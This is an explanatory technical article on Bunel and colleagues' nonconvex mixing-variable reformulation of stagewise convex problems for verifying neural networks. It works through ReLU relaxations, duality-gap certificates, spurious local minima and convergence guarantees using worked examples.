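# Bunel and colleagues' nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex problems for neural network verification

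## What problem did the method set out to solve faster?

In *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, Bunel, Hinder and colleagues described a way to solve a class of convex optimisation problems by turning them into nonconvex problems with simpler constraints. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2020, a major machine learning conference. Rudy Bunel and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham worked at DeepMind, Srinadh Bhojanapalli at Google Research, and Oliver Hinder at Google Research and the University of Pittsburgh. Bunel and Hinder contributed equally.

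Bunel and colleagues reformulated stagewise convex problems as nonconvex ones to solve them faster, mainly for neural network verification. This is an odd choice because people usually go to some trouble to make a problem convex. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so a solver that only moves downhill ends up at a global minimum.

### Verification as a minimisation

Verification means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. One example is proving that an image classifier that labels an image s₀ correctly gives the same label to every image in S, the set of images that differ from s₀ by at most some small ε in every pixel. From an input s, the network computes unit values z₁, …, zₙ, each from the input and the earlier unit values, then computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. To rule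 out a rival class, a verifier finds the minimum, over all s in S, of the correct class's score minus the rival's. If that minimum is positive, no image in S makes the network prefer the rival. With ten classes, there are nine such minimisations per image, and the network is robust around s₀ if all nine minima are positive.

An attacker can approach the same minimum from above by searching for an image that the network misclassifies, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) warned in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that tests against weak attacks had already led to wrong conclusions about which networks were robust. Proving robustness requires a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum.

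Finding the minimum exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every network. The difficulty comes from the activation functions. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get the pre-activation a, then outputs max(a, 0). The problem would be linear and easy if we knew which units were on (a > 0) and which were off, but n undecided units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Exact solvers search through the patterns and discard many at once, which works on small networks. But Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input to a network with 300 units.

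### The relaxation of a ReLU

A convex relaxation is a convex problem whose feasible set contains every true behaviour of the network, so its minimum cannot exceed the true minimum. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the property or the relaxation may be too loose to prove it. This uncertainty is the tradeoff for a problem that a solver can finish in polynomial time.

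Rüdiger Ehlers published the standard relaxation for ReLU networks in 2017. Suppose a unit's pre-activation a always lies between two numbers l and u, with l negative and u positive. The relaxation replaces the equation z = max(a, 0) with the two inequalities μ ≤ z ≤ η, where

μ = max(a, 0) and η = u(a − l)/(u − l).

The lower function μ is the ReLU itself. The upper function η is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. Together they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, call this the Δ-relaxation. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over the interval. When l and u have the same sign, no relaxation is needed because the unit either passes a through unchanged or outputs 0.

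The triangle is therefore the best possible relaxation of one unit, but a network made of triangles may not be a good relaxation of the whole network. For example, let the input s range over [−1, 1], let two units z₁ and z₂ both equal ReLU(s), and let the objective be z₁ − z₂. The two units are always equal in the real network, so the true minimum is 0. In the relaxation, each unit has its own triangle, with l = −1 and u = 1, and the units no longer have to be equal. At s = 0, z₁ can take its lower bound of 0 while z₂ takes its upper bound of 1/2, which gives the relaxed minimum of −1/2.

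The claim that z₁ − z₂ + 1/4 is positive for every s is true, but this relaxation cannot prove it because the expression's relaxed minimum is −1/4. A better solver would not help, since it would only reach the same minimum sooner.

### The stagewise problem

Bunel and colleagues stated their method for a wider class of problems, of which the ReLU relaxation is one member. The general form is: minimise f(s, z) over s in S and z₁, …, zₙ, subject to

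μᵢ(s, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) ≤ zᵢ ≤ ηᵢ(s, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) for every i.

Here S is a convex set, f and all the μᵢ are convex, and all the ηᵢ are concave. Each variable zᵢ lies between μᵢ and ηᵢ, which are functions of the input s and the earlier variables. These conditions make the feasible set convex. In a network, s is the image, the zᵢ are the unit values, and f is the difference between two class scores.

Stagewise convex problems also include optimal control, because each state of the system depends on the previous state and the control input. Other examples are Markov decision processes (planning problems with random outcomes) in which an adversary sets the rewards, and isotonic regression, which fits values that must follow a given order.

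The method also needs a condition that Bunel and colleagues list as Assumption 3. For any s in S and any values z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁ that satisfy their own constraints, μᵢ must not exceed ηᵢ at that point. This means that any feasible start extends to a complete feasible solution, because each zᵢ can be chosen in turn from the interval set by the earlier choices, and that interval is never empty.

For the ReLU relaxation, this depends on how l and u were found. The line η lies above the ReLU only for a between l and u. Outside that range it drops below the ReLU, which leaves the interval for z empty. So a must stay within [l, u] for every partial solution of the relaxed problem, including those the real network cannot produce. Bounds built layer by layer ensure this. One way is to minimise and maximise each unit's pre-activation over the relaxation of the units before it. The resulting bounds contain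 the value of a for every feasible partial solution, because the optimisation covers all of them. Plain interval arithmetic also works, because a relaxed unit value never leaves the interval that the arithmetic assigns to it.

Bounds that are too tight can break the condition. For instance, the example could have a third ReLU with pre-activation z₁ − z₂. In the true network, z₁ − z₂ is always 0, so an exact solver would return l = u = 0, and the upper function would be 0 everywhere. But in the relaxation, z₁ − z₂ can reach 1/2, where the lower function is 1/2, so the interval is empty. Optimising over the relaxation of the first two units instead gives l = −1/2 and u = 1/2, and the condition holds.

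### What the existing solvers lacked

For ReLUs the relaxation is a linear program. Good software for linear programs has existed for decades, but it is slow on programs this large. The standard interior-point and simplex methods repeatedly factorise a system of linear equations, which is fast only if most coefficients are zero. In a network layer where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, most are nonzero. Stopping early doesn't help much either: Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) found in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that cutting off the commercial solver Gurobi partway made the bounds much worse without a comparable saving in time.

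General first-order methods, which use only gradients, avoid the factorisation. Each step takes about as much computation as a matrix-vector product, but the number of steps can be large, and on some problems with a long chain of variables it grows with the length of the chain. These methods also produce no feasible solutions along the way, which makes it hard to compute a duality gap (the difference between the value of a feasible solution and a proven lower bound) and therefore to tell when to stop. Projecting each iterate onto the feasible set would fix this, but for these constraints the projection generally requires a second-order solver.

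Other researchers instead loosened the relaxation until it needed no solver. Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network. In the two-unit example, it gives 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1, so the bound on the difference is −1, compared with −1/2 from the triangles. A family of methods that includes CROWN and DeepPoly bounds each unit with one straight line below and one above, then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the bound depends only on the input. The tightness of the bound depends on the slope of the lower line. In the example, a slope of 1/2 gives −1/2, while a slope of 0 or 1 gives −1.

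The 2020 reformulation had to beat the specialised solver of Dvijotham and colleagues, a dual method called DeepVerify in the later experiments. This method starts from the original nonconvex problem and replaces each equation linking the layers with a penalty in the objective, equal to a multiplier times the amount by which the equation fails. Only the lower and upper limits on each unit, l and u, remain as constraints. For fixed multipliers, the problem splits into one small problem per unit, each with a closed-form solution. For a ReLU, it is enough to compare the values at l, 0 and u. The sum of the solutions' values is a valid bound for *any* choice of multipliers, since a true behaviour of the network satisfies every equation and its penalty is therefore zero. The method then improves the multipliers with subgradient steps (gradient steps for functions with kinks), and the user can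 stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

The two-unit example is small enough to do by hand. Call the pre-activations a₁ and a₂. Both must equal s, and DeepVerify replaces those two equations with the penalties ν₁(s − a₁) and ν₂(s − a₂). Three separate minimisations over [−1, 1] are left:

- ReLU(a₁) − ν₁a₁
- −ReLU(a₂) − ν₂a₂
- (ν₁ + ν₂)s

With both multipliers at 0, the minima are 0, −1 and 0, so the bound is −1, no better than the interval bound. With ν₁ = 1/2 and ν₂ = −1/2, the minima are 0, −1/2 and 0, so the bound is −1/2, the best that any choice of multipliers gives. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks the best bound from their dual equals the optimum of Ehlers's linear program, even though the dual starts from the nonconvex problem and does not use the triangle relaxation.

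Lagrangian decomposition, the method of the other 2020 paper by Bunel with De Palma, cuts the network into larger pieces. Each piece keeps the relaxation of one layer of activations together with the linear layer that follows. Neighbouring pieces hold their own copies of the values they share, and the multipliers penalise disagreement between the copies. At convergence the bound equals DeepVerify's. Before convergence it is at least as tight for the same multipliers, and there are fewer multipliers to tune. The authors also tried these solvers inside an exact verifier with a limit of one hour per property. On the wide network of their test set, 51% of the properties ran out of time with Gurobi, 20% with DeepVerify's dual and 18% with the decomposition. (Gurobi ran on one CPU and the other two on a GPU, but being able to use a GPU is much of the point of such solvers.)

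### Twenty-two CPU-years and a barrier

Salman and colleagues' experiments show how slow the relaxation could be to solve with standard software. They solved it to optimality for a range of networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The tightest version needs the best bounds l and u for every unit, and finding each bound means solving a separate linear program. The study ran around 100 million solver jobs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. Most jobs took seconds, but together they took more than 22 CPU-years. Bunel and colleagues cite that figure as the reason to want a faster method.

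Salman and colleagues asked whether the fast methods were loose because they solved the relaxation badly or because the relaxation itself was loose. They first proved that, for common activation functions, the best unit-by-unit relaxation and the Lagrangian dual of the original problem have the same optimum, which limits how tight either approach can be. Then they measured how far this limit is from the true value. The table gives the robust error for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in three ways. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, or that some perturbation of size ε can make it misclassify.

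| Training | ε | Exact solver (range left after one hour per image) | Relaxation solved to optimality | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | at most 65.70% | at most 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 14.45% (finished) | at most 17.24% | at most 18.32% |

In the second row, solving the relaxation exactly rather than approximately lowers the bound by about ten points. The bound is still at least 27 points above the true error, and no solver for this relaxation can reduce that gap. The bound is much tighter in the third row because training had pushed the network towards weights for which the relaxation is accurate. The usefulness of a fast solver therefore depends a good deal on how the network was trained.

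The barrier applies to methods that relax each activation separately, given only its pre-activation. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues overcame it by relaxing a unit together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as a function of all its inputs. Describing this relaxation exactly can require exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time. Their fast propagation method verified more cases than solving the triangle relaxation to optimality did. But for a unit with a single input, the new relaxation is the same as the triangle, so the two-unit example stays at −1/2. Closing that gap requires a relaxation that treats the two units jointly.

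Bunel and colleagues kept the triangle relaxation and tried to solve it faster. They noted that the tighter relaxation also fits the stagewise form, except that it is not smooth, and left it for future work.

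## How does the reformulation work, and how does it certify its answer?

In a stagewise problem, each zᵢ lies between the bounding functions μᵢ and ηᵢ. Bunel and colleagues replaced zᵢ with a number that gives its position in that interval. This number, the mixing variable θᵢ, runs from 0 to 1, and

zᵢ = (1 − θᵢ)μᵢ + θᵢηᵢ.

The variable equals its lower function when θᵢ = 0, its upper function when θᵢ = 1, and the midpoint of the two when θᵢ = 1/2. The unknowns are now s and θ₁, …, θₙ, and the only remaining constraints are that s lies in S and each θᵢ lies in [0, 1].

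### Forward and backward passes

Given s and θ, a forward pass computes z₁ through zₙ in order. It evaluates μ₁ and η₁ at s and mixes them to get z₁, then evaluates μ₂ and η₂ at s and z₁ and mixes them to get z₂, and so on. The reformulated objective ψ₀(s, θ) is the value of f at the end of this pass.

For an undecided ReLU unit with pre-activation a between l and u, the substitution gives

z = (1 − θ) max(a, 0) + θu(a − l)/(u − l).

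With θ fixed, this is an activation function of a, made of two straight pieces. So ψ₀ is the output of a network with the original weights but slightly different activations, and the solver adjusts the input and the shape of each activation together.

Projection takes little computation because no constraint links one variable to another. If a gradient step takes θᵢ to 1.3, projection clips it to 1, the nearest allowed value. When S limits each pixel separately, the same clipping works for the pixels. In the original problem, a change in z₁ moves the limits on z₂, which move the limits on z₃, so a projection has to adjust all the variables at once.

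The gradient comes from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when training a network. Let ψᵢ be the objective as a function of s, z₁, …, zᵢ and the remaining mixing variables, with the forward pass supplying only the variables after zᵢ. Then yᵢ = ∂ψᵢ/∂zᵢ is the rate at which the objective changes when zᵢ changes and the later variables respond. A backward pass computes these rates from i = n down to 1:

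yᵢ = ∂f/∂zᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ yⱼ [(1 − θⱼ) ∂μⱼ/∂zᵢ + θⱼ ∂ηⱼ/∂zᵢ].

The derivative with respect to a mixing variable is ∂ψ₀/∂θᵢ = yᵢ(ηᵢ − μᵢ). When yᵢ is positive, a lower zᵢ is better, so descent moves θᵢ towards 0; when yᵢ is negative, it moves θᵢ towards 1. The same pass also gives the derivatives with respect to s.

The reformulated problem has these simple constraints, but it is no longer convex. The formula for zᵢ multiplies θᵢ by functions of s and the earlier variables, and a product of two variables is generally not convex even when each factor is linear. With several layers, the products become nested, since z₂ contains θ₂ times a function of z₁, which already contains θ₁. A NeurIPS reviewer of Bunel and colleagues' paper asked whether some other convex formulation could exploit the same structure without this complication, which the paper doesn't rule out.

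One benefit shows up in a problem that is hard for ordinary first-order methods: maximise xₙ, where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and each later xᵢ lies between −1 and xᵢ₋₁. The optimum has every xᵢ equal to 1. Bunel and colleagues sketched a proof that standard primal-dual methods started at x = 0 need at least n − 1 iterations before x₁ moves at all, because each iteration passes information only one link along the chain. After the substitution, the quantity to minimise is

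ψ₀ = 1 − (1 + x₁)θ₂θ₃⋯θₙ.

The start x = 0 corresponds to x₁ = 0 and every θᵢ = 1. There the derivative with respect to x₁ is −1, so one step of size 1 reaches the optimum. The backward pass has carried the information along the whole chain. (The paper gives the start as θ = 0, but for n ≥ 3 the gradient is zero there and descent would not move.)

### Why the optimum stays the same

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, when μᵢ ≤ ηᵢ for every i, the two problems have the same feasible values and therefore the same global optimum. The proof is short. Take any feasible (s, z) of the original problem and set

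θᵢ = (zᵢ − μᵢ)/(ηᵢ − μᵢ),

or any number in [0, 1] if the two functions are equal at that point. Since zᵢ lies between them, θᵢ lies in [0, 1], and the forward pass returns the same z and the same objective value. In the other direction, take any s in S and any θ with entries in [0, 1]. The forward pass makes each zᵢ a weighted average of μᵢ and ηᵢ, so it lies between them and satisfies the original constraint.

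Assumption 3 guarantees μᵢ ≤ ηᵢ at every step of the forward pass, so every pair (s, θ) that the solver visits gives a feasible solution of the convex problem.

Bunel and colleagues used a pair of curves to show what happens without the assumption. Their example has one variable z, with lower bound μ = s² − 1, upper bound η = 1 − s² and objective f = z. On S = [−1, 1], the curves enclose a lens-shaped region whose lowest point is z = −1 at s = 0. If S is [−1.5, 1.5] instead, the curves cross at s = ±1, and beyond those points the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. At s = 1.2, the lower bound is 0.44 and the upper bound is −0.44, so no z is feasible. The forward pass still returns a value, which is −0.44 when θ = 1.

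This can change the answer. The reformulated objective is (1 − 2θ)(s² − 1), which falls to −1.25 at s = 1.5 and θ = 1, while the true optimum of the convex problem is −1. The error can only make the optimum too low, because the first half of the proof, which doesn't need the assumption, shows that the reformulation keeps every feasible solution of the original problem. It may also add infeasible solutions with lower objective values.

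### The link to adversarial attacks

If every θᵢ in a ReLU network is fixed at 0, each zᵢ equals μᵢ, which is the ReLU itself. The forward pass is then that of the real network, and projected gradient descent on s alone is an ordinary gradient-based attack. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, likewise describe the standard attack as projected gradient descent on the difference between the correct class's score and a rival class's score.

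The reformulation extends an attack by giving the attacker one extra control, θ, per undecided unit. When θ is 0, a negative objective value means the image is misclassified. For other values of θ, a negative value may come from unit values that the network cannot produce, and the only way to check is to run the image through the network. The lowest value with θ fixed at 0 is the true minimum of the verification problem, and the lowest value with θ free is the relaxed minimum. The difference between them measures how loose the relaxation is.

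### The two-unit example

The example of two units that both equal ReLU(s) is not in Bunel and colleagues' paper, and neither are the calculations here. For s in [−1, 1], each unit has μ = max(s, 0) and η = (s + 1)/2, so the width of each interval is (1 − |s|)/2. When the forward pass subtracts z₂ from z₁, the common lower function cancels and leaves

ψ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₂)(1 − |s|)/2.

When θ = (0, 0), this equals 0 for every s, which is the real network's value. If the mixing variables are left free, the value is again −1/2, as in the relaxation.

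The function is not convex. It equals −1/2 at s = 0 with θ = (0, 1), and 0 at s = 1 with θ = (1, 0). At their midpoint, s = 1/2 with θ = (1/2, 1/2), it equals 0, but a convex function could be at most −1/4 there.

Gradient descent solves it anyway. Suppose it starts in the middle, at s = 0 and θ = (1/2, 1/2), where ψ₀ = 0. The derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ are 1/2 and −1/2, and the derivative with respect to s is 0 because the objective doesn't depend on s when θ₁ = θ₂. One step of size 1 moves θ to (0, 1) and leaves s at 0, where the value is −1/2, the optimum of the relaxation.

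### A lower bound from the backward pass

Reaching −1/2 doesn't prove that it is the minimum. A value of ψ₀ is an upper bound on the relaxed minimum, but proving robustness requires a lower bound. Bunel and colleagues obtained one from Lagrangian duality, which adds each constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier. For the multipliers, they used the rates yᵢ already computed in the backward pass.

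Write yᵢ⁺ = max(yᵢ, 0) and yᵢ⁻ = max(−yᵢ, 0). The Lagrangian is

L(s, z, y) = f + Σᵢ (yᵢ⁺μᵢ − yᵢ⁻ηᵢ − yᵢzᵢ).

For fixed y, the original convex problem's Lagrangian is convex in s and z. The objective f is convex, yᵢ⁺μᵢ is a non-negative multiple of a convex function, −yᵢ⁻ηᵢ is convex because ηᵢ is concave, and yᵢzᵢ is linear. In this Lagrangian z varies independently of θ, so the nonconvexity of ψ₀ does not affect it.

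At any feasible point, L is at most f. The added term is yᵢ(μᵢ − zᵢ) if yᵢ is positive and yᵢ⁻(zᵢ − ηᵢ) if yᵢ is negative, and in both cases it is zero or negative because μᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ ηᵢ. The minimum of L over any set that contains all feasible points is therefore no higher than f*, the optimum of the convex problem.

Minimising L exactly could take another solver. But a convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the solver can minimise the tangent at the current point instead:

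f* ≥ L(s, z, y) + min ∇L · (ŝ − s, ẑ − z),

where the minimum is over all ŝ in S and ẑ in Z, and Z is a box that contains every feasible z. Interval bound propagation can supply such a box for a ReLU network. A linear function is easy to minimise over a box: each coordinate goes to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. No step of this argument requires the current point to be optimal, or even close, so the bound is valid at every iteration.

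The duality gap is the current value f minus this lower bound:

Δ = Σᵢ (yᵢzᵢ − yᵢ⁺μᵢ + yᵢ⁻ηᵢ) + max ∇L · (s − ŝ, z − ẑ).

The formula in the paper's main text has a sign error in its last term, where it uses ŝ − s and ẑ − z. The appendix has the correct order. For the curves on [−1, 1], at s = 1 and z = 0, the main-text formula gives a gap of 0, which would certify 0 as the minimum when the minimum is −1. The correct formula gives a gap of 4 and a lower bound of −4, which is loose but valid.

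The same curves show the gap closing. Here y = 1 throughout, so L = s² − 1, and a solver that starts at s = 0.5 and θ = 0.5 with steps of size 1/2 finishes in two steps:

| Steps taken | s | θ | Current value | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −2.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first step improves only the solution, but the second also improves the bound because the tangent at s = 0 is flat and touches the Lagrangian at its minimum.

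More generally, Bunel and colleagues showed in their appendix that the gap depends on the quantities

rᵢ = θᵢyᵢ⁺ + (1 − θᵢ)yᵢ⁻.

Each rᵢ is zero when zᵢ is at the end of its interval determined by the sign of yᵢ. The sum in Δ equals Σᵢ rᵢ(ηᵢ − μᵢ), which vanishes when every rᵢ is zero. The derivatives of L with respect to z vanish too, and those with respect to s match the derivatives of ψ₀. The remaining gap is the improvement that the gradient of ψ₀ predicts from moving s within S, which is zero once no such move helps. This makes the multipliers from the backward pass a good choice, although any others would also give a valid bound.

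For verification, the solver can stop as soon as the lower bound is positive, which proves the property, or the current value is zero or negative, which shows that the relaxation can't prove it. DeepVerify, by contrast, has to search for good multipliers, and it doesn't produce feasible solutions of the relaxation to compare its bound with.

### What the kink does to the bound

In the two-unit example the rates are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, whatever s and θ are. The terms in z₁ and z₂ cancel, and the Lagrangian is

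L = max(s, 0) − (s + 1)/2 = −(1 − |s|)/2.

Its exact minimum is −1/2, at s = 0. Gradient descent reached the same value, so the gap is zero, which proves that −1/2 is optimal for the relaxation.

The tangent version is less reliable. The ReLU has a kink at s = 0, and any slope from 0 to 1, called a subgradient, gives a line that touches the ReLU there and never rises above it. A subgradient of 1/2 makes the tangent of L flat, and the bound is −1/2. A subgradient of 0, which most software returns for a ReLU at zero, gives L a slope of −1/2, and the bound falls to −1. The straight-line methods gave the same bounds for lower lines with slopes of 1/2 and 0, since a tangent to the ReLU is one of those lines.

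At any s other than 0, even 0.001, the tangent follows one arm of |s| down to −1 at the far end of the interval, so getting closer to the optimum doesn't help. For the smooth curves, the bound approaches −1 steadily as s approaches 0. The paper's theory therefore assumes smooth functions, whose gradients exist and change continuously. The ReLU relaxation doesn't satisfy this assumption. At a kink, the bound remains valid but is no longer guaranteed to become tight. Bunel and colleagues suggested replacing the functions with smooth approximations or using a method designed for kinks, and left both to future work.

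### How it differs from low-rank methods

Most earlier work on reformulating convex problems as nonconvex ones dealt with semidefinite programs, in which the unknown is a symmetric matrix X with no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers for these run out of memory once X has more than a few thousand rows, according to *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs* (2018). Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro proposed writing X as RRᵀ, where R has as many rows as X but only a few columns. This works when the problem has a low-rank solution. Because RRᵀ never has negative eigenvalues, the eigenvalue constraint is no longer needed.

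Chiu and Zhang applied the idea to verification. For a classifier of MNIST digits with one layer of 200 ReLUs, the semidefinite relaxation needs a 986 × 986 matrix with nearly a million entries. They found that at most ten columns were enough, which leaves fewer than 10,000 entries. This reduction made a tighter relaxation practical. On one adversarially trained network, they certified 76.2% of test images as robust, compared with 20.9% for methods based on the triangle relaxation. An attack showed that no more than 77.4% could be robust.

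Bunel and colleagues' substitution saves no variables, since it replaces n values of z with n values of θ. They wanted faster convergence and a certificate, and they kept the looser relaxation. (Chiu and Zhang's method also yields a certificate, with a lower bound that holds for any valid multipliers.)

The two reformulations also differ in where a descent method can get stuck. Factorising the matrix destroys convexity and may create new places to get stuck, as Waldspurger and Waters (2018) point out in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*, but Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2016) proved in *The non-convex Burer–Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs* that for a broad class of these programs the factorised problem almost never has a spurious local minimum. Bunel and colleagues' reformulation can have spurious local minima even in the one-variable example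 with the two curves, so they had to design an algorithm that avoids them.

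## When does gradient descent reach the global optimum?

In the example with the two curves, the reformulated objective on [−1, 1] is ψ₀ = (1 − 2θ)(s² − 1), with a minimum of −1 at s = 0 and θ = 0. Its derivatives are

∂ψ₀/∂s = 2s(1 − 2θ) and ∂ψ₀/∂θ = 2(1 − s²).

(The paper misprints the first as (1 − 2θ)(2s − 1).)

Suppose projected gradient descent starts at s = 0.9 and θ = 0.8 with steps of size 0.1. The derivatives in θ and s are 0.38 and −1.08, so the first step takes θ to 0.762 and s to 1.008, which projection clips to 1. The two curves meet at s = 1, so z is 0 for every θ and the derivative in θ is 0. The derivative in s is negative, so projection returns s to 1 after every further step, and the value stays at 0. This point is a spurious local minimum because ψ₀ is nonnegative at every s when θ is above 1/2, so no small move improves on 0.

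Whether descent gets stuck in this way depends on whether θ falls below 1/2 before s moves too far outwards. While θ is above 1/2, s moves outwards and θ falls at a rate proportional to the distance between the curves. At s = 0.9 that distance is only 0.38, and θ falls too slowly. From s = 0.5 and θ = 0.8, where the distance is 1.5, three steps of the same size bring θ down to 0.38 while s reaches only 0.60, and s then moves back towards 0.

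Starting at θ = 1/2, as Bunel and colleagues did in their experiments, avoids the trap in this example unless s starts at exactly ±1, where both derivatives are zero. The derivative in s is zero at first, but θ drops below 1/2 on the first step, and s then moves inwards. With many variables, starting at 1/2 is less reliable because the sign of yᵢ, the rate at which the objective changes with zᵢ, can flip after θᵢ has already moved to one end.

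### Progress away from degenerate points

Bunel and colleagues define a set K_γ of variables that might keep gradient descent from reaching the global optimum. A variable i belongs to K_γ if its interval is narrow, ηᵢ − μᵢ ≤ γ, and rᵢ = θᵢyᵢ⁺ + (1 − θᵢ)yᵢ⁻ from the duality gap is positive, meaning θᵢ is not at the end of [0, 1] towards which yᵢ pushes it. (The paper prints yᵢ⁻ as min(yᵢ, 0) in this definition, but it should be max(−yᵢ, 0), because the printed version would exclude every variable with a negative yᵢ.) When γ = 0, the set contains only variables whose bounding functions meet exactly.

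A variable in K_γ can cause trouble for descent, but it doesn't always. At s = 1 and θ = 0.2, the variable in the example belongs to K₀, but the derivative with respect to s is positive, so descent moves away from the edge. Some variables in K_γ are always harmless. If μᵢ and ηᵢ are the same function, as for a ReLU that is always on, zᵢ doesn't depend on θᵢ, and a solver can drop θᵢ from the problem. For an undecided ReLU, the two functions are equal only when the pre-activation reaches l or u.

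Lemma 1 of the paper concerns points where K_γ is empty for some γ > 0. Let L be the smoothness constant of ψ₀, a limit on how fast its gradient can change, and let δ be the decrease in ψ₀ that a step of size 1/L is sure to achieve. Then, provided δ ≤ L/2, the duality gap Δ satisfies

Δ² ≤ L(√2·D + 2c/γ)² δ.

Here D is the diameter of S, and c bounds the widths of the intervals and how quickly those widths change. The derivative in θᵢ is yᵢ times the width, so in a wide interval a misplaced θᵢ produces a large derivative and a step makes good progress. If progress is small, the rᵢ must be small. The rest of the gap is the possible improvement from moving s, which is also small. A nearly stationary point is therefore nearly optimal, even though ψ₀ is not convex.

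Theorem 2 turns this into a convergence guarantee. If K_γ is empty at every iterate, descent reaches a gap of at most ε within

1 + 2Δ₁/L + L(√2·D + 2c/γ)²/ε

iterations, where Δ₁ is the gap at the start. The growth as 1/ε is the same as for ordinary gradient descent on a smooth convex function, and the proof is almost identical. It allows any step that lowers ψ₀ by at least δ, including steps chosen by a backtracking line search or a safeguarded accelerated method.

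The bound can be very loose. For the two curves, L is about 5.1, D is 2 and c is 8. From s = 0.5 and θ = 1/2, the interval is never narrower than 1.5, so γ can be anything below 1.5. For a gap of 0.01 the theorem then allows more than 90,000 iterations. Steps of size 1/L take 11. (Neither figure is in the paper.)

### Escaping the trap

When K₀ is not empty, Bunel and colleagues use a routine that works backwards from the last variable to the first. For each variable in K₀, it sets θᵢ to 0 if yᵢ is positive and to 1 if yᵢ is negative. The variable's interval has zero width, so changing θᵢ does not change any z. By Lemma 2, K₀ is empty afterwards. The routine takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

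In the trap at s = 1 and θ = 0.762, y is 1, so the routine sets θ to 0. This leaves the value at 0 but changes the derivative in s from −1.05 to 2. The next gradient step, with step size 0.1, takes s to 0.8 and the value to −0.36, and after ten steps the value is below −0.98.

Gradient descent can get stuck in the same way on the ReLU relaxation. In the two-unit example, ψ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₂)(1 − |s|)/2, which has a minimum of −1/2. Starting from s = 0.9 and θ = (0.9, 0.1), one step of size 1/2 reaches s = 1. There, both units' intervals shrink to single points, and descent stops with ψ₀ = 0. Since y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, the routine resets θ to (0, 1), and four more steps bring s to 0 and ψ₀ to its minimum.

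The backward order matters because yᵢ depends on the mixing variables that come after i. An example is the chain problem of maximising xₙ, with ψ₀ = 1 − (1 + x₁)θ₂θ₃⋯θₙ. When x₁ and every θ are 0, only yₙ is nonzero, and gradient descent cannot move if n ≥ 3. A forward sweep would therefore change only θₙ, which leaves descent stuck if n ≥ 4. The backward sweep sets θₙ to 1, which makes yₙ₋₁ nonzero, so it then sets θₙ₋₁ to 1, and so on down to θ₃. Two gradient steps of size 1 then reach the optimum. The first moves θ₂ and the second moves x₁.

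This routine handles points where an interval has closed exactly. Descent can also approach such a point indefinitely without reaching it, in which case K₀ is empty at every iterate. To handle this, Algorithms 2 and 3, in the paper's appendix, also change mixing variables whose intervals are narrow but still open. This is harder to analyse because changing θ now moves z, which can raise the objective. The algorithms must ensure that the next gradient step lowers the objective by more than the change raised it. Theorem 3 guarantees a duality gap of ε after a number of gradient computations that grows as ε⁻³, without assuming that the iterates avoid degenerate points. Theorem 2's bound contains 1/(γ²ε), so it would give the same exponent if γ had to shrink in proportion to ε. Making the gap ten times smaller can therefore require a thousand times as many gradient computations, compared with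 ten times as many under Theorem 2.

### Where the change of variables has no inverse

Later work on changes of variables helps explain why the traps occur only where bounding functions meet. In *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024) proved that local minima at a given point in the new variables correspond to local minima of the original problem for every continuous objective exactly when the map from new to old variables is open at that point. Open means that small moves in the new variables reach every nearby feasible point of the original problem. One of their counterexamples is a plane curve that crosses itself, parametrised by a curve in space that doesn't. Descent along one strand can stop at the crossing even though moving along the other strand would lower the objective.

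Their paper doesn't treat stagewise problems, but a version of the theorem in its appendix requires only continuity and applies to variables confined to a box. When every interval has positive width, the formula θᵢ = (zᵢ − μᵢ)/(ηᵢ − μᵢ) recovers θ continuously from z. The map is then open, so a local minimum of ψ₀ gives a local, and therefore global, minimum of the convex problem. This argument doesn't use smoothness, so unlike Lemma 1 it covers the ReLU relaxation. It doesn't give a convergence rate or rule out stationary points that are not minima.

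Where an interval shrinks to a single point, the formula becomes 0/0. In the example with the two curves, every θ gives the same point at s = 1. With θ near 0.762, small moves reach only points close to the curve z = 0.524(1 − s²) and cannot reach anything below z = 0. With θ near 0, they cannot reach the upper half, which is harmless when the objective is z but would leave gradient descent stuck if it were −z. No value of θ is therefore safe for every objective, and the escape routine has to choose θ by the sign of y.

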